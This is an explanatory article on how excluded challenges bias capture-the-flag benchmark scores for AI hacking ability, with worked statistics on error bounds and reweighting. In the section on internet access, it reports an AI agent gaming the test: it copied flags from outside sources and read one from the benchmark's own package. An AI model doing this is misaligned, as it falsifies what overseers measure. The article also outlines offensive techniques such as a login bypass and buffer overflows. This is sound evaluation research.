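# Survivorship bias in the capture-the-flag challenges used to test AI hacking ability

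## From competition challenges to benchmark tasks

Capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs) are computer security contests. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program, website, encrypted file or other system, and a team proves that it has broken in by submitting the string. In the attack-defence format, each team protects its own copy of the same services while trying to steal flags from its rivals. In the jeopardy format, teams solve separate puzzles from a board, called CTF challenges, which are worth different numbers of points.

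To measure how well AI systems can hack, researchers have turned many old jeopardy challenges into benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which anyone can score a model. Only some of each competition's challenges are included, because others need special hardware or a human judge, have lost their files, or no longer run. A benchmark score therefore describes performance on the included challenges, and whether it also holds for the rest depends on how the two groups differ.

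### The six categories

Organisers sort challenges by type, and most of the challenges in AI benchmarks fall into six categories. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) collects 200 challenges from CSAW, New York University's annual Cybersecurity Awareness Week competition. Its sample challenges illustrate each category.

| Category | What the player does | Example from CSAW |
|---|---|---|
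| crypto | Breaks encryption, usually with mathematics | An administrator's code contains the flag and equals the sum of three other users' codes, but the player sees only encrypted versions |
| web | Exploits a flaw in a website or web server | A server waits at a known address, and the player must find requests that make it give up the flag |
| forensics | Recovers hidden information from digital evidence | A file of seemingly random numbers is really a QR code |
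| rev (reverse engineering) | Works out what a program does without its source code | A program will not print its flag until the player finds out what it expects |
| pwn | Exploits a program's memory errors | A program accepts more input than its buffer can hold, and the player uses the overflow to take control |
| misc | Solves whatever fits nowhere else | An Android app appears to do nothing, and the player must discover what it really does |

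The category mix of a set of challenges is the share that falls in each category. Challenges also vary in difficulty. Challenge writers at CSAW give each challenge between 1 and 500 points according to how hard they judge it to be, and the final round is much harder than the qualifying round.

### Why developers and governments use them

An AI system attempts a challenge as an agent, which is a language model inside a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. *Cybench*, a benchmark of 40 challenges by Zhang, Perry and colleagues, describes one from the Hong Kong competition HKCert. The agent receives the source files of a website that asks for a username, a password and a one-time code. It reads the files from a command line and finds the username and password in one of them. It finds in another that the site checks the one-time code with PHP's loose comparison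 operator, which accepts the value "true" in place of the correct code. The agent sends the leaked credentials and that value to the live server and gets the flag back.

A program scores each attempt by comparing the submitted string with the correct flag. Shao and colleagues count this as one of the main attractions of CTF challenges, and add that a challenge tests whether a model can carry out a procedure of many steps, while a multiple-choice exam tests mostly knowledge. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) likewise attributes the popularity of CTF challenges to their clear tasks and automatically checkable results. Automatic checking also makes it easy to repeat attempts. Shao and colleagues ran each model five times on every challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt produced the flag. Researchers call this measure pass@5, or pass@k for k attempts.

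Competitions also supply human results. Zhang and colleagues record each challenge's first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The models they tested in 2024 solved no challenge unaided with a first solve time above 11 minutes. That limit is out of date as a measure of AI skill, but it showed that the time human teams need is a good guide to what agents find hard.

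Zhang and colleagues wrote for policymakers and model providers who want to measure what such agents could do for an attacker and in penetration testing, where a company pays someone to attack its own systems. Shao and colleagues point to the same interest at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI, whose preparedness framework tracks dangerous capabilities. The UK government's science and technology department helped to fund their work. Old challenges have stayed in use as models have improved. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and four other recent models on four benchmarks, including Zhang and colleagues' set, with 240 challenges in total.

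### Where a challenge can be lost

The web example in the table was a 50-point challenge called "smug-dino" in the 2023 CSAW qualifying round. It reached the benchmark, but it could have dropped out at any of five stages on the way.

Players of smug-dino received no files, only the address of a running server. Nobody outside the organising team had a copy, so the challenge would have been lost when the server was switched off if the organisers had not published it. An encrypted file that players downloaded is more likely to survive, since they may still have it on their disks. Zhang and colleagues also depended on organisers' goodwill, and they thank four of them for releasing their challenges with detailed solutions.

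The challenge files then had to remain complete in an archive. Shao and colleagues worked from CSAW's public code repositories and checked, among other things, for files lost during maintenance since the competition.

Next, a benchmark builder had to select the challenge and package it, usually in a container, a software environment that runs a challenge the same way on any machine. Shao and colleagues used Docker, a common container system, and attached to each challenge a small data file with its name, description, network address and flag. The agent sees everything in that file except the flag. The build instructions for older CSAW challenges called for particular outdated versions of other software, so the builders distribute prebuilt containers.

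Shao and colleagues then had to validate the challenges. For each one that needs a server, they checked by hand that other machines could connect to it from inside and outside its Docker network. For the others, they checked that the configuration and source files were complete. They also confirmed that challenges could still be solved after years of changes in the surrounding software.

The smug-dino challenge can still stop working for later users. The test program downloads its container from a public store when a run begins, so the challenge depends on that store and on a network set-up that the builders do not control. A user who finds the server dead can repair it, keep the challenge anyway or drop the challenge. Dropping it changes the set of challenges behind the score, and keeping it unrepaired counts a technical fault as a failure by the model. In Shao and colleagues' own runs,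 7.4% of GPT-4's failures and 10.7% of GPT-3.5's were failures to connect to a challenge, although a wrong command from the model can also cause these.

The source pool is all the challenges that a benchmark's builders could have used. An exclusion is the removal of a challenge by the builders or a later user, and the surviving set is what remains to be scored after all exclusions. Challenges that organisers never published, or that no archive kept, are missing from the source pool, so even a complete list of a builder's exclusions may not account for every challenge in the competition. Shao and colleagues, for example, start their count at the 568 challenges they had managed to collect, of which they validated 200.

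### Survivorship bias

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from Abraham Wald, a statistician who studied damage to aircraft during the Second World War. In an invented example, Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, supposed that the engines made up 27% of a plane's surface but took only 19% of the hits found on returning planes. From that shortfall he calculated that a single hit on the engines would bring a plane down 39% of the time, against 5% for a hit on the fuselage, so the part with the fewer holes was the more dangerous place to be hit. (The popular version, in which he talks the military out of armouring the wrong parts, has a solid core, but Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found little evidence for its best details.)

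In a CTF benchmark, survivorship bias is the error of treating the surviving challenges as representative of the original pool when their survival depended on features that affect the score. The bias requires a feature, such as dependence on a graphical program, that makes a challenge both more likely to drop out and easier or harder for an agent to solve. If a disk failure wiped out challenges at random, the score would be less precise but not biased. The score would also be unbiased if every lost challenge had used an obscure file format that made no difference to an AI system.

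Wald's method also shows what is needed to correct for the bias. He assumed that hits fell on each part of a plane in proportion to its area, so he could compare the holes in the returning planes with the pattern he expected across all planes. The equivalent for a benchmark is a list of every challenge in the source pool, with its category and difficulty, which benchmark users could check to see which kinds are missing. They still wouldn't know how an AI system would have done on the missing challenges, whereas Wald knew that the missing planes had gone down. The bias could therefore push a score up or down.

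### Two things a score may represent

Readers can interpret a benchmark score as an estimate of the share of challenges from human competitions that the model would solve. They can also take it for a measure of how well the model would attack real systems, which were not built as puzzles.

Shao and colleagues report that Claude 3 scored 1,500 points on the 2022 CSAW finals, above the median of 1,321 for the 53 human teams. Those teams had 26 challenges to attempt, while the benchmark contains 11 from that round. Adding the missing challenges could not have lowered the model's point total, but it could have raised or lowered the percentage of challenges solved.

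Real offensive work differs even more from CTF challenges, because an attacker has no flag to look for and no promise that a flaw exists. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) notes that many evaluations still emphasise success in curated settings over sustained interaction with realistic environments. For this reason, some researchers have changed what they build tests from. *SecRespond* (2026) contrasts the containers of the two CTF benchmarks described above with CyberGym, a test built on real software projects, in which agents found bugs that the projects' maintainers had missed.

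Restoring every lost challenge would make a benchmark score more representative of the competitions, but the competitions would still differ from real attacks. The evidence on exclusions mostly concerns the competitions. It is also relevant to real security work when the excluded kinds of challenge are the more realistic ones, as in at least one case. Shao and colleagues left out CSAW's incident response category, which simulates real security incidents and which they describe as harder to validate than the rest.

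### Deliberate choice and practical limits

Builders leave out some challenges by choice. Zhang and colleagues picked their 40 from four competitions to be recent, meaningful and widely spread in difficulty. Choosing recent challenges guards against contamination, which occurs when a challenge or its solution is in a model's training data and the model can recall the answer instead of working it out. In their tests, nearly all the tasks that models solved dated from after the models' training data ended. The researchers never meant the set to mirror the competitions, so the mistake lies in reading a score on it as a score on everything those competitions contained.

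Other exclusions follow from practical limits. Shao and colleagues wanted a broad set and regretted its gaps, explaining that they had not finished validating the missing challenges. No stated rule describes which challenges such a process leaves out. If quick and simple challenges pass validation first, the set over-represents them, even though nobody decided that it should.

In practice the two kinds of exclusion overlap. A builder who chooses recent challenges to avoid contamination also avoids the old ones whose software is hardest to revive, and the finished list looks the same whichever reason the builder had. Practical limits also depend on earlier decisions about the test. Shao and colleagues give the agent a Linux command line and a program that checks flags, so a task that ends in a written judgement does not fit their system. In the *SecRespond* benchmark, an agent investigates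 a computer system after a break-in and writes a report, which a language model grades against a list of checkpoints. This method allows tasks without a flag, but the grader can be wrong.

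## Why some challenges cannot be used

Human players in a CTF competition can use any device they own, search the web and ask the organisers for help. An automated test runs hundreds of challenges with nobody watching, and other researchers need to be able to repeat it later. Most exclusions happen because a challenge written for people at a live event does not work under those conditions.

### What an automated test requires

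The agent has to do everything by typing commands and reading text. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI models on InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 challenges from the high-school practice site picoCTF. They banned text editors such as vim, which take over the terminal and wait for keystrokes, because plain commands were simpler and more reliable.

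The challenge also has to run on ordinary hardware, either on one computer or in a closed network of containers. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) hosted the containers for three CTF benchmarks on a virtual machine with four processor cores and 32 GB of memory. The language model ran on a separate, far more powerful server. Testers reset the containers between attempts so that every attempt starts from the same state.

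Old challenges also have to be run without internet access, because their solutions are online. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, gave an agent a web search tool and ran it on *NYU CTF Bench*. Its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, but the logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source. On one challenge it installed the benchmark's own Python package and read the flag from there. Human players search the web too, as Lee and colleagues point out, so cutting off internet access also removes a legitimate tool. Many testers compromise; Shao and colleagues, for example, let the agent download extra software.

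Finally, the checking program must have the correct flag, which is a problem when the original competition varied it. *HackSynth* (2024) notes that picoCTF flags can change over time and from user to user, while InterCode-CTF keeps a single saved copy. A test can still use a challenge with a changing flag if it can look up the current one. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, packaged 658 challenges for training agents, and some of these generate a new flag whenever the container starts and save it in a file inside.

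### Images and graphical programs

An agent that handles only text cannot view images or read the output of a graphical program. In *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2024) dropped a challenge from the 2023 CSAW qualifying round because it required image input, which most models at the time did not accept. For this reason, Turtayev and colleagues dropped two picoCTF challenges, and Wei and colleagues dropped the same two.

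Some challenges that look visual can be solved using only text. A person would use a phone to scan the QR code hidden in CSAW's file of numbers, but an agent can write a program that decodes it without seeing the image. An agent can also convert CSAW's Android app back into readable code instead of tapping through its screens. The obstacle is greatest when a program can't easily extract the information, as with a photograph of a place or a flag in distorted handwriting.

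The forensics and misc categories lose the most challenges, since theirs often hide information in images and other media. The lost challenges are probably more often easy than hard, at least by human standards, because a person can read a flag off a picture in seconds. The difficulty of graphical programs is harder to predict. A short click-through puzzle is easy, while a game whose code is hard to analyze may be among the hardest challenges in a competition.

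### Special hardware

A container holds only software, so it cannot by itself run a challenge that requires receiving a radio signal or using hardware such as an electronic conference badge or industrial controller. It also normally runs only programs built for the host computer's type of processor. For the 2017 final at DEF CON, a hacker conference, the organisers invented a processor called cLEMENCy, whose bytes had nine bits instead of the usual eight. They gave the teams an emulator, a program that imitates one kind of processor on another. Anyone reusing those challenges in a benchmark would have to package the emulator with them.

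Most competitions put hardware challenges under rev, pwn or misc, although some give them their own category. Few hardware challenges reach public archives. *CTF Archive* (Gupta, Gabani and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 700 old challenges that students can play in a web browser, two of which concern radio frequencies. Both run in a container like the rest, so neither can require a physical receiver. Such a challenge can use a recording of the signal instead, which makes it closer to forensics.

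Excluding hardware challenges probably removes more hard tasks than easy ones, because players need unusual equipment and the knowledge to use it. Some hardware challenges are easy, such as a badge that prints its flag as soon as someone plugs in the right cable, but nobody can solve that challenge without the badge, which an agent does not have.

### Outside services

Some challenges depend on a website or platform that neither the organisers nor the testers control. Shao, Chen and colleagues dropped a CSAW challenge that required access to Discord, a chat platform. To keep it, they would have needed accounts for their agents and a way to reset the chat before every attempt. If a challenge used a commercial cloud service, testers would also have to pay for each run.

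Challenges that rely on public web pages can also become unusable. Turtayev and colleagues excluded one InterCode-CTF challenge because information on a website had changed and no longer matched the stored flag, so an agent could have followed every step correctly and still failed.

Testers can sometimes replace an external service with a local one. In a cross-site scripting attack, a common type of web challenge, the attacker plants code in a page, and a visitor's browser runs it and sends the stolen data to a web server the attacker controls. In a live competition, that server is usually on the public internet. Shao, Chen and colleagues instead started a small web server inside the agent's container and saved its log where the agent could read it. The attack worked the same way, so the task did not require a public server.

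Challenges that rely on a server or website become unusable when it closes. This affects web challenges and the misc challenges that ask players to find facts about a person or place online. It also affects binary exploitation (pwn) challenges, because organisers keep the flag on a server so that players can't read it from their own disk without exploiting anything. Most of the challenges Turtayev and colleagues excluded from InterCode-CTF relied on internet resources that had disappeared, and only one of the four binary exploitation challenges was left after all their exclusions.

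Losing a service can remove easy or hard challenges, depending on the service. Organisers often hide a free flag in their chat channel to encourage players to join, so losing chat challenges removes some of the easiest ones. Losing a pwn server tends to remove harder challenges, because the player has to build an exploit that works on someone else's machine, whereas many reverse-engineering and cryptography challenges end once the player has understood a file.

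### Several machines and live opponents

Shao and colleagues packaged each challenge in *NYU CTF Bench* to run in a single container. Some competition challenges need more than one, such as those where the player breaks into an office computer and uses it to reach a database that is not visible from outside. Docker can start several connected containers at once, so a builder could include such a challenge with more set-up work.

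Contests with live opponents pose a more basic problem. In an attack-defence contest, rivals repair their services, change their tactics and attack back, and a team's score depends on how well its rivals do this. An archive can keep the vulnerable program but not the people who were defending it. Software can play the opponents, as it did in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, where machines found and repaired flaws in real time. But DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran it, designed that contest for machines from the start. A benchmark builder adapting an old human contest would have to invent the opponents, and scores against different invented opponents would not be comparable.

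Even without an opponent, an agent's actions may have lasting effects on a target. Wei and colleagues call such an environment stateful and give the example of a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. They contrast it with a program on the attacker's own disk, which the attacker can restore and try again as often as they like. With a budget of eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, their agent could make up to 33 attempts at each task if it could start afresh each time, but only one if the target was stateful. Pass@k therefore suits only targets that the tester can reset.

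Excluding attack-defence contests mainly affects the pwn and web categories, which account for most of the services in those contests. It almost certainly removes hard tasks, since players have to do everything a static challenge requires while an opponent tries to stop them.

### Answers that a person must judge

Shao, Chen and colleagues ran two tests using challenges from the 2023 CSAW round, and each test excluded different challenges. The automated test excluded the nine incident response challenges because they depended heavily on human involvement. The other test, in which a person passed messages between the model and the challenge, allowed those nine but excluded four web challenges because the model could not reach a server from a chat window. The automated test included all four.

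Flag checking also loses information about the challenges that are kept. In the separate test, where people assessed the chatbots' answers, Claude solved 6 of 21 challenges and correctly explained another 8 without solving them. The automated system could not assess explanations and counted only flags.

Human judgement matters most for incident response and for the misc challenges that involve persuading or deceiving someone. It is hard to say whether leaving these out makes a benchmark easier. An investigation can be hard to grade because it is long and has several acceptable conclusions, but its individual steps are not necessarily harder than breaking a cipher. A model that reasons well but makes small technical mistakes would probably do better on these tasks than on ones where a single wrong character loses the flag.

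### Challenges that no longer rebuild

A challenge may be suitable for an automated test but fail to start. Gupta and colleagues found missing files, poor instructions, neglected container images and incompatible operating system kernels in existing archives. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and containers share the kernel of the computer they run on. They also found that libc, the standard library that most Linux programs need, was often missing. A pwn challenge can depend on one exact version of libc, because the attack may rely on where functions sit in memory. With a different version, the program may run normally even though the intended attack no longer works.

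Missing files can affect any category. Wei and colleagues excluded an InterCode-CTF challenge because its description referred to missing files. Benchmarks that once worked can also fail for later users. *CyberEvolver* (2026) left out eight *NYU CTF Bench* challenges that did not start reliably in its test environment, and Lee and colleagues had to repair or drop others.

Some challenges can still be used after parts of them are lost. For some entries in the *CTF Archive*, Gupta and colleagues could find only the finished program, which contained the flag. With no working service to confirm answers, they wrote a small checker that stores a hash of the flag, a scrambled version from which the original can't easily be recovered. The checker hashes a player's answer in the same way and compares the two. This works only if someone has already found the correct flag, and Zhuo and colleagues found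 four errors in the archive's collection.

Pwn and web challenges are the most fragile because they usually need a running service with specific software versions. A crypto challenge that consists of a script and an encrypted message is much less likely to break. Complicated challenges have more parts that can break, so failed rebuilds should remove hard tasks more often than easy ones. Losing old challenges can have the opposite effect. They break more often, but they are also more exposed to contamination, so current models may find some of them easy.

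### Licences

A builder may also be unable to distribute a challenge that works. If its author published it without a licence, copyright applies, and the builder needs permission to include it in a public benchmark. The three benchmarks that Wei and colleagues used are all free to share. InterCode-CTF and Cybench have permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse, while NYU CTF Bench has the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code under the same licence.

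Commercial training sites are the most likely source of licensing problems because they charge for access to some of their material. *HackSynth* reports that several research groups had tested agents on challenges from one such site, Hack The Box, but that there was no standard set of them. The paper does not attribute this to copyright. *Cybench* includes challenges from a Hack The Box competition, so an owner's permission can evidently solve licensing problems.

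Licences could affect a model's score indirectly, even though they have no direct connection with a challenge's category or difficulty. A company has most reason to hold back its newest challenges, and those are the least likely to be in the model's training data.

### What has changed by 2026

A builder can remove some of these obstacles by improving the test equipment. Others are part of the task, and removing them means changing what the player has to do. Lost files and restrictive licences fit neither group, because they depend on which files people kept and what uses they allow.

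| Reason for exclusion | Where the obstacle lies | What helps in 2026 | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and graphical programs | Equipment | Models that read images and operate a desktop | Builders must add a screen to the test |
| Special hardware | Mostly equipment | Emulators and recorded signals | Tasks that involve handling or measuring a real device |
| Outside services | Equipment, unless the live service is the subject of the task | Local copies | Content that nobody can copy or freeze |
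| Several machines | Equipment | Networks of containers or virtual machines | Extra set-up work |
| Live opponents | Task | Software opponents | No agreed standard for how they should behave |
| Human judgement | Task | Language models as graders | Grading errors |
| Failed rebuilds | Surviving records | Automatic packaging and virtual machines with old software | Files that nobody kept |
| Licences | Law | Permission from the owner | Owners who refuse or cannot be found |

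Vision has changed most, as leading models now accept images and some can control a computer by looking at its screen and moving the mouse. Test sets have changed more slowly. *HackWorld* (2025) evaluates agents of this kind on 36 web challenges, but it took all of them from *NYU CTF Bench*, *Cybench* and InterCode-CTF, whose builders had selected them for agents that type commands. It therefore tests a new way of attempting the surviving challenges and restores none of the excluded ones. The choice of model also matters. In 2025, Wei and colleagues still had to drop the two picture challenges because their agent handled only text.

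Virtual machines and emulators can run most challenges that need an old kernel or an unusual processor. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it can run an outdated operating system on a modern computer. An emulator reproduces a processor's instructions but usually not its physical behaviour, so if the player has to find a secret key by measuring a chip's power use, the tester still needs the chip or a recording of the measurements.

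Builders could restore incident response challenges by using a model grader like the one in *SecRespond*. They would also need people to check a sample of the grades, because the grader may accept a confident but mistaken report.

Packaging challenges has become much faster. Zhuo and colleagues report that setting up a challenge by hand can take an expert up to an hour. Their automatic system, in which a language model writes the configuration files, took half a second on average, and 650 of the 658 challenges passed its checks in three separate runs. The checks confirmed that each container started and that its service responded. This does not prove that a player could still solve the challenge, although the researchers also tested a tenth of the challenges by hand.

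That success rate is also subject to survivorship bias. All 658 challenges came from the *CTF Archive*, whose maintainers had already got them working and written instructions for rebuilding them. Zhuo and colleagues passed over several other archives, mostly because they were poorly maintained, lacked a standard format or covered only one category. They expect more varied collections to need stronger methods, such as agents that work out which software a challenge requires.

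## How much exclusions can distort a score

Suppose that a benchmark leaves out a share *e* of its source pool. A model solves a share *K* of the kept challenges and would solve a share *D* of the dropped ones. The published score is K. The score on the whole pool would be an average of the two solve rates, weighted by the number of challenges behind each:

pool score = (1 − e)K + eD

Anyone who reads the published score as a pool score makes an error equal to the difference:

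error = K − [(1 − e)K + eD] = e(K − D)

If a builder drops 40% of the challenge pool, and the model solves 60% of the kept challenges but would solve only 35% of the dropped ones, the published score is 10 percentage points too high. If the model would solve 85% of the dropped ones, the score is 10 points too low. Whether the score is too high or too low depends only on whether the model would do worse or better on the dropped challenges, and if it would do equally well on both groups, there is no error, however many were dropped.

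Survey researchers use the same formula for people who do not answer. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, imagine a survey whose respondents spend an average of $201 a quarter on clothing. If 5% of the sample does not respond and those people spend an average of $228, the survey average is $1.35 too low. A 40% nonresponse rate raises the error to $10.80. If the missing 40% spend an average of $501, the error is $120.

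D depends on how a tester would have run the dropped challenges, whereas a person who skips a survey has a clothing bill regardless of how the survey is run. If a challenge no longer runs, D should refer to a repaired copy. If a challenge is built around a picture, D also depends on whether the tester gives the model a way to see the picture.

### Category mix and difficulty

Exclusions can change the category mix and remove the harder or easier challenges within a category. In a hypothetical pool of 100 challenges that illustrates both effects, most crypto challenges remain, but two thirds of the web and pwn challenges are excluded.

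| Category | Pool | Kept | Solved among kept | Dropped | Would be solved among dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crypto | 40 | 30 | 24 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| web | 30 | 10 | 6 (60%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| pwn | 30 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 50 | 34 (68%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |

The published score is 68% and the pool score is 54%, so the error is 14 points. This matches the formula: 0.5 × (68 − 40) = 14.

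Crypto, the model's best category, makes up 40% of the pool but 60% of the surviving set. Weighting each category's published solve rate by the category's share of the pool removes this distortion and gives 0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 62. The change in category mix therefore accounts for 6 of the 14 points.

The other 8 points come from differences in difficulty within web and pwn. In each, the model's solve rate is 20 points higher on the kept challenges than on the dropped ones. Each category adds 4 points, which is its share of the pool (0.3) times the fraction of its challenges that were dropped (2/3) times the 20-point gap.

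In general, let p be a category's share of the pool and k its share of the surviving set, and let e, K and D now refer to that category alone. The two effects, summed over all categories, are:

category-mix effect = sum of (k − p) × K

within-category effect = sum of p × e × (K − D)

Other weightings divide the same total differently. This one is convenient because anyone with a list of the pool's categories can calculate the category-mix effect from published results. The within-category effect depends on D, which nobody has measured.

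OpenAI used a similar split, by difficulty instead of category, for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real software bugs. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks and rejected 68.3%, mostly because the descriptions were vague or the tests might fail a correct fix. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new 500-task version, partly because the new version had a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose within individual difficulty levels, as OpenAI would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks at every level. Removing impossible tasks corrects a score, so a source pool should contain only challenges that somebody could solve.

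The two effects can also cancel out. Suppose the model would solve 15 of the 20 dropped web challenges and 11 of the 20 dropped pwn challenges, perhaps because builders dropped simple puzzles that happened to need a browser window. The pool score would be 68%, the same as the published score, and reweighting would wrongly lower it to 62%.

### Which losses reweighting can correct

Whether reweighting helps depends on why the challenges are missing. If they were lost at random, the score is less precise but not biased, so it needs no correction. If a random half of the invented pool survived, the score would fall within 5 points of the true 54% about two-thirds of the time.

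Losses may also be random within each category but more common in some categories than others. A server shutdown might destroy most web challenges and few crypto challenges, regardless of difficulty. Statisticians call this "missing at random", even though the losses depend on category. The published score is biased only because the category mix has changed, so reweighting the categories corrects it on average.

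Groves and Couper give an example in which reweighting removes almost all of the bias. In their hypothetical survey of people who have left a welfare programme, respondents have been unemployed for an average of 3.2 months and nonrespondents for 6.5. Nearly all of the gap arises because the group with the longest unemployment answered least often. Within each group, respondents and nonrespondents have been unemployed for almost the same time on average. Reweighting the groups to their true sizes gives an overall average of 3.955 months, against a true figure of 3.966.

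Reweighting fails when the chance of losing a challenge depends on its difficulty, even within a category. If complicated web challenges break more often than simple ones, the surviving web challenges are easier on average than the original set, and giving them more weight does not correct for that. This is why reweighting the invented pool gives 62% instead of 54%.

A builder who has recorded the difficulty of every challenge can reweight by difficulty as well as category. This works only as well as the difficulty measure predicts what the model finds hard. First solve times were a good predictor for the models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024, but difficulty for humans is not always a good guide. In NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the US standards institute's statistical work, question writers' difficulty labels for a set of science questions were only weakly related to how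 hard 22 language models found them.

Reweighting also makes the score depend heavily on a few challenges. In the invented pool, solving one more pwn challenge would raise the published score by 2 points but the reweighted score by 3. If a whole category is missing, as incident response is from *NYU CTF Bench*, there are no results to reweight.

The surviving web challenges look the same whether the lost ones were harder or easier, so a benchmark user cannot tell from them which kind of loss occurred. Jiang and Ding (2016) faced the same problem in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, where they studied HIV prevalence in Malawi with some people's test results missing. They point out that the missing-at-random assumption is untestable.

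Running more tests on the surviving set does not help either. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrated this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using chatbot conversations in which users had rated every response. They drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, even though the margins of error shrank. Repeating every surviving challenge 100 times would likewise give a precise estimate of K but no information about D.

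Even a slight tendency for easier challenges to survive can matter when the builder drops a large share of the pool. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) sets out a formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that expresses the same error through a correlation:

error = ρ × √(e / (1 − e)) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between whether a challenge is kept and whether the model solves it, and σ is the standard deviation of results across the pool, which is about 0.5 when the model solves around half the challenges. With a weak correlation of 0.1, the error is 1.1 points if the builder drops 5% of the pool and 6.8 points if the builder drops 65%.

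### The widest possible error

A reader who is unwilling to guess at D can still work out how far off the score could be. At worst the model would solve none of the dropped challenges, and at best it would solve all of them. The pool score must therefore lie between

(1 − e)K and (1 − e)K + e

The economist Charles Manski proposed bounds of this kind for missing outcomes in 1989 and devoted the first chapter of his book *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) to the subject. Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) shows that the distance between the bounds equals the share of outcomes that are missing, which for a benchmark is e.

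| Share dropped | Published score | Lowest possible pool score | Highest possible pool score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| 50% (the invented pool) | 68% | 34% | 84% |
| 65% | 60% | 21% | 86% |
| 65% | 98% | 34.3% | 99.3% |

With 5% of challenges missing, the bounds are narrow enough to settle most questions. With 65% missing, a model with a published score of 60% could solve anywhere from 21% to 86% of the full pool. The statistician William Cochran rejected a similar worst-case method for surveys because its errors were too large to be useful. Manski replies that wide bounds accurately reflect what the data show, and that researchers should accept them when they have no credible way to narrow them.

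Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* applies the calculation to a real test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its computers. A model that solved every other task and none of those 16 would have a published score 3.2 points too high. Epoch AI expects a much smaller effect, since models had already solved 11 of the 16 in earlier runs elsewhere. (It now labels the benchmark as flawed.)

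Additional assumptions can narrow the bounds. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding them one at a time and reporting how much each contributes. Suppose that 20 of the 50 dropped challenges in the invented pool were lost in a disk failure unrelated to their category or difficulty. The other 80 then represent the whole pool, and 30 of them are missing, so e falls from 50% to 37.5%. The bounds narrow from 34–84% to 42.5–80%. Jiang and Ding use this reasoning in the Malawi study, where some results were missing because of careless record-keeping or because people had moved away.

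If we also assume that the model would do no better on the dropped challenges than on the kept ones, the upper bound falls to the published score, leaving a range of 42.5% to 68%. This assumption is reasonable if most of the dropped challenges are complicated ones that failed to rebuild, but not if they are simple picture puzzles and the model can see pictures. Stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible answers, which Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

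Testers can also measure D by repairing a few of the dropped challenges. If they picked 10 of the 50 at random and the model solved 4, they would estimate the pool score at 54%, with a standard error of about 7 points. They would have to repair those 10 however much work it took, because repairing the 10 easiest to fix instead could introduce survivorship bias again.

### Scores near 0% or 100%

If a share e of the challenges is dropped and the model scores K on the rest, the published score K can be too high by at most eK, if the model would solve none of the dropped challenges, and too low by at most e(1 − K), if it would solve all of them. These two limits become more unequal as K approaches 0 or 1.

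If a model scores 98% on the challenges that were kept and 65% of the pool is missing, its score could be up to 1.3 points too low or up to 63.7 points too high. A score of 100% cannot be too low, because the model could not do better than that on the missing challenges. Near zero, the larger possible error is in the other direction. With the same exclusions, a score of 5% could be at most 3.3 points too high but almost 62 points too low.

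Exclusions were therefore more likely to hide ability when models solved few challenges. Now that models solve most of them, exclusions are more likely to exaggerate it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a set of CTF challenges, the harder of which had been very difficult for both novices and technical users, even with eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025. People without cyber expertise can now solve the whole set with AI agents.

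This limit does not mean that a score near 100% is far too high, since the model might also solve all the dropped challenges. The limit also applies only to the pool score. A model with a perfect score may be able to solve challenges harder than any in the competition, in which case the score understates its hacking ability.

### Rankings of models

A benchmark can misstate every model's score and still rank the models correctly. If models A and B attempt the same surviving set, the error in A's measured lead is

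e × [(A's lead on the kept challenges) − (A's lead on the dropped challenges)]

The error disappears if A's lead is the same on the kept and dropped challenges. The order reverses only if B has a large enough lead on the dropped ones. Suppose A scores 68% and B scores 64% on the kept challenges. If 5% of the pool was dropped, B would need to lead by more than 76 points on the dropped challenges to overtake A. If 65% was dropped, a lead of just over 2 points would be enough.

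In image recognition, rankings have held up better than scores. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on new images collected for ImageNet, a benchmark in which models identify what a photograph shows. On one version of the new test, the eleven models that had ranked highest each lost between 0.5 and 0.8 points, and none moved more than one place. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that ImageNet rankings support broader conclusions than its scores, because models that do well on it also tend to do well on other image benchmarks.

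CTF rankings may be less stable than ImageNet rankings. The new ImageNet photographs tested the same skill as the old ones, but dropped CTF challenges often require skills that the kept ones don't, such as reading an image or operating a graphical program. Two models could be equally good at the command line but differ widely on those tasks.

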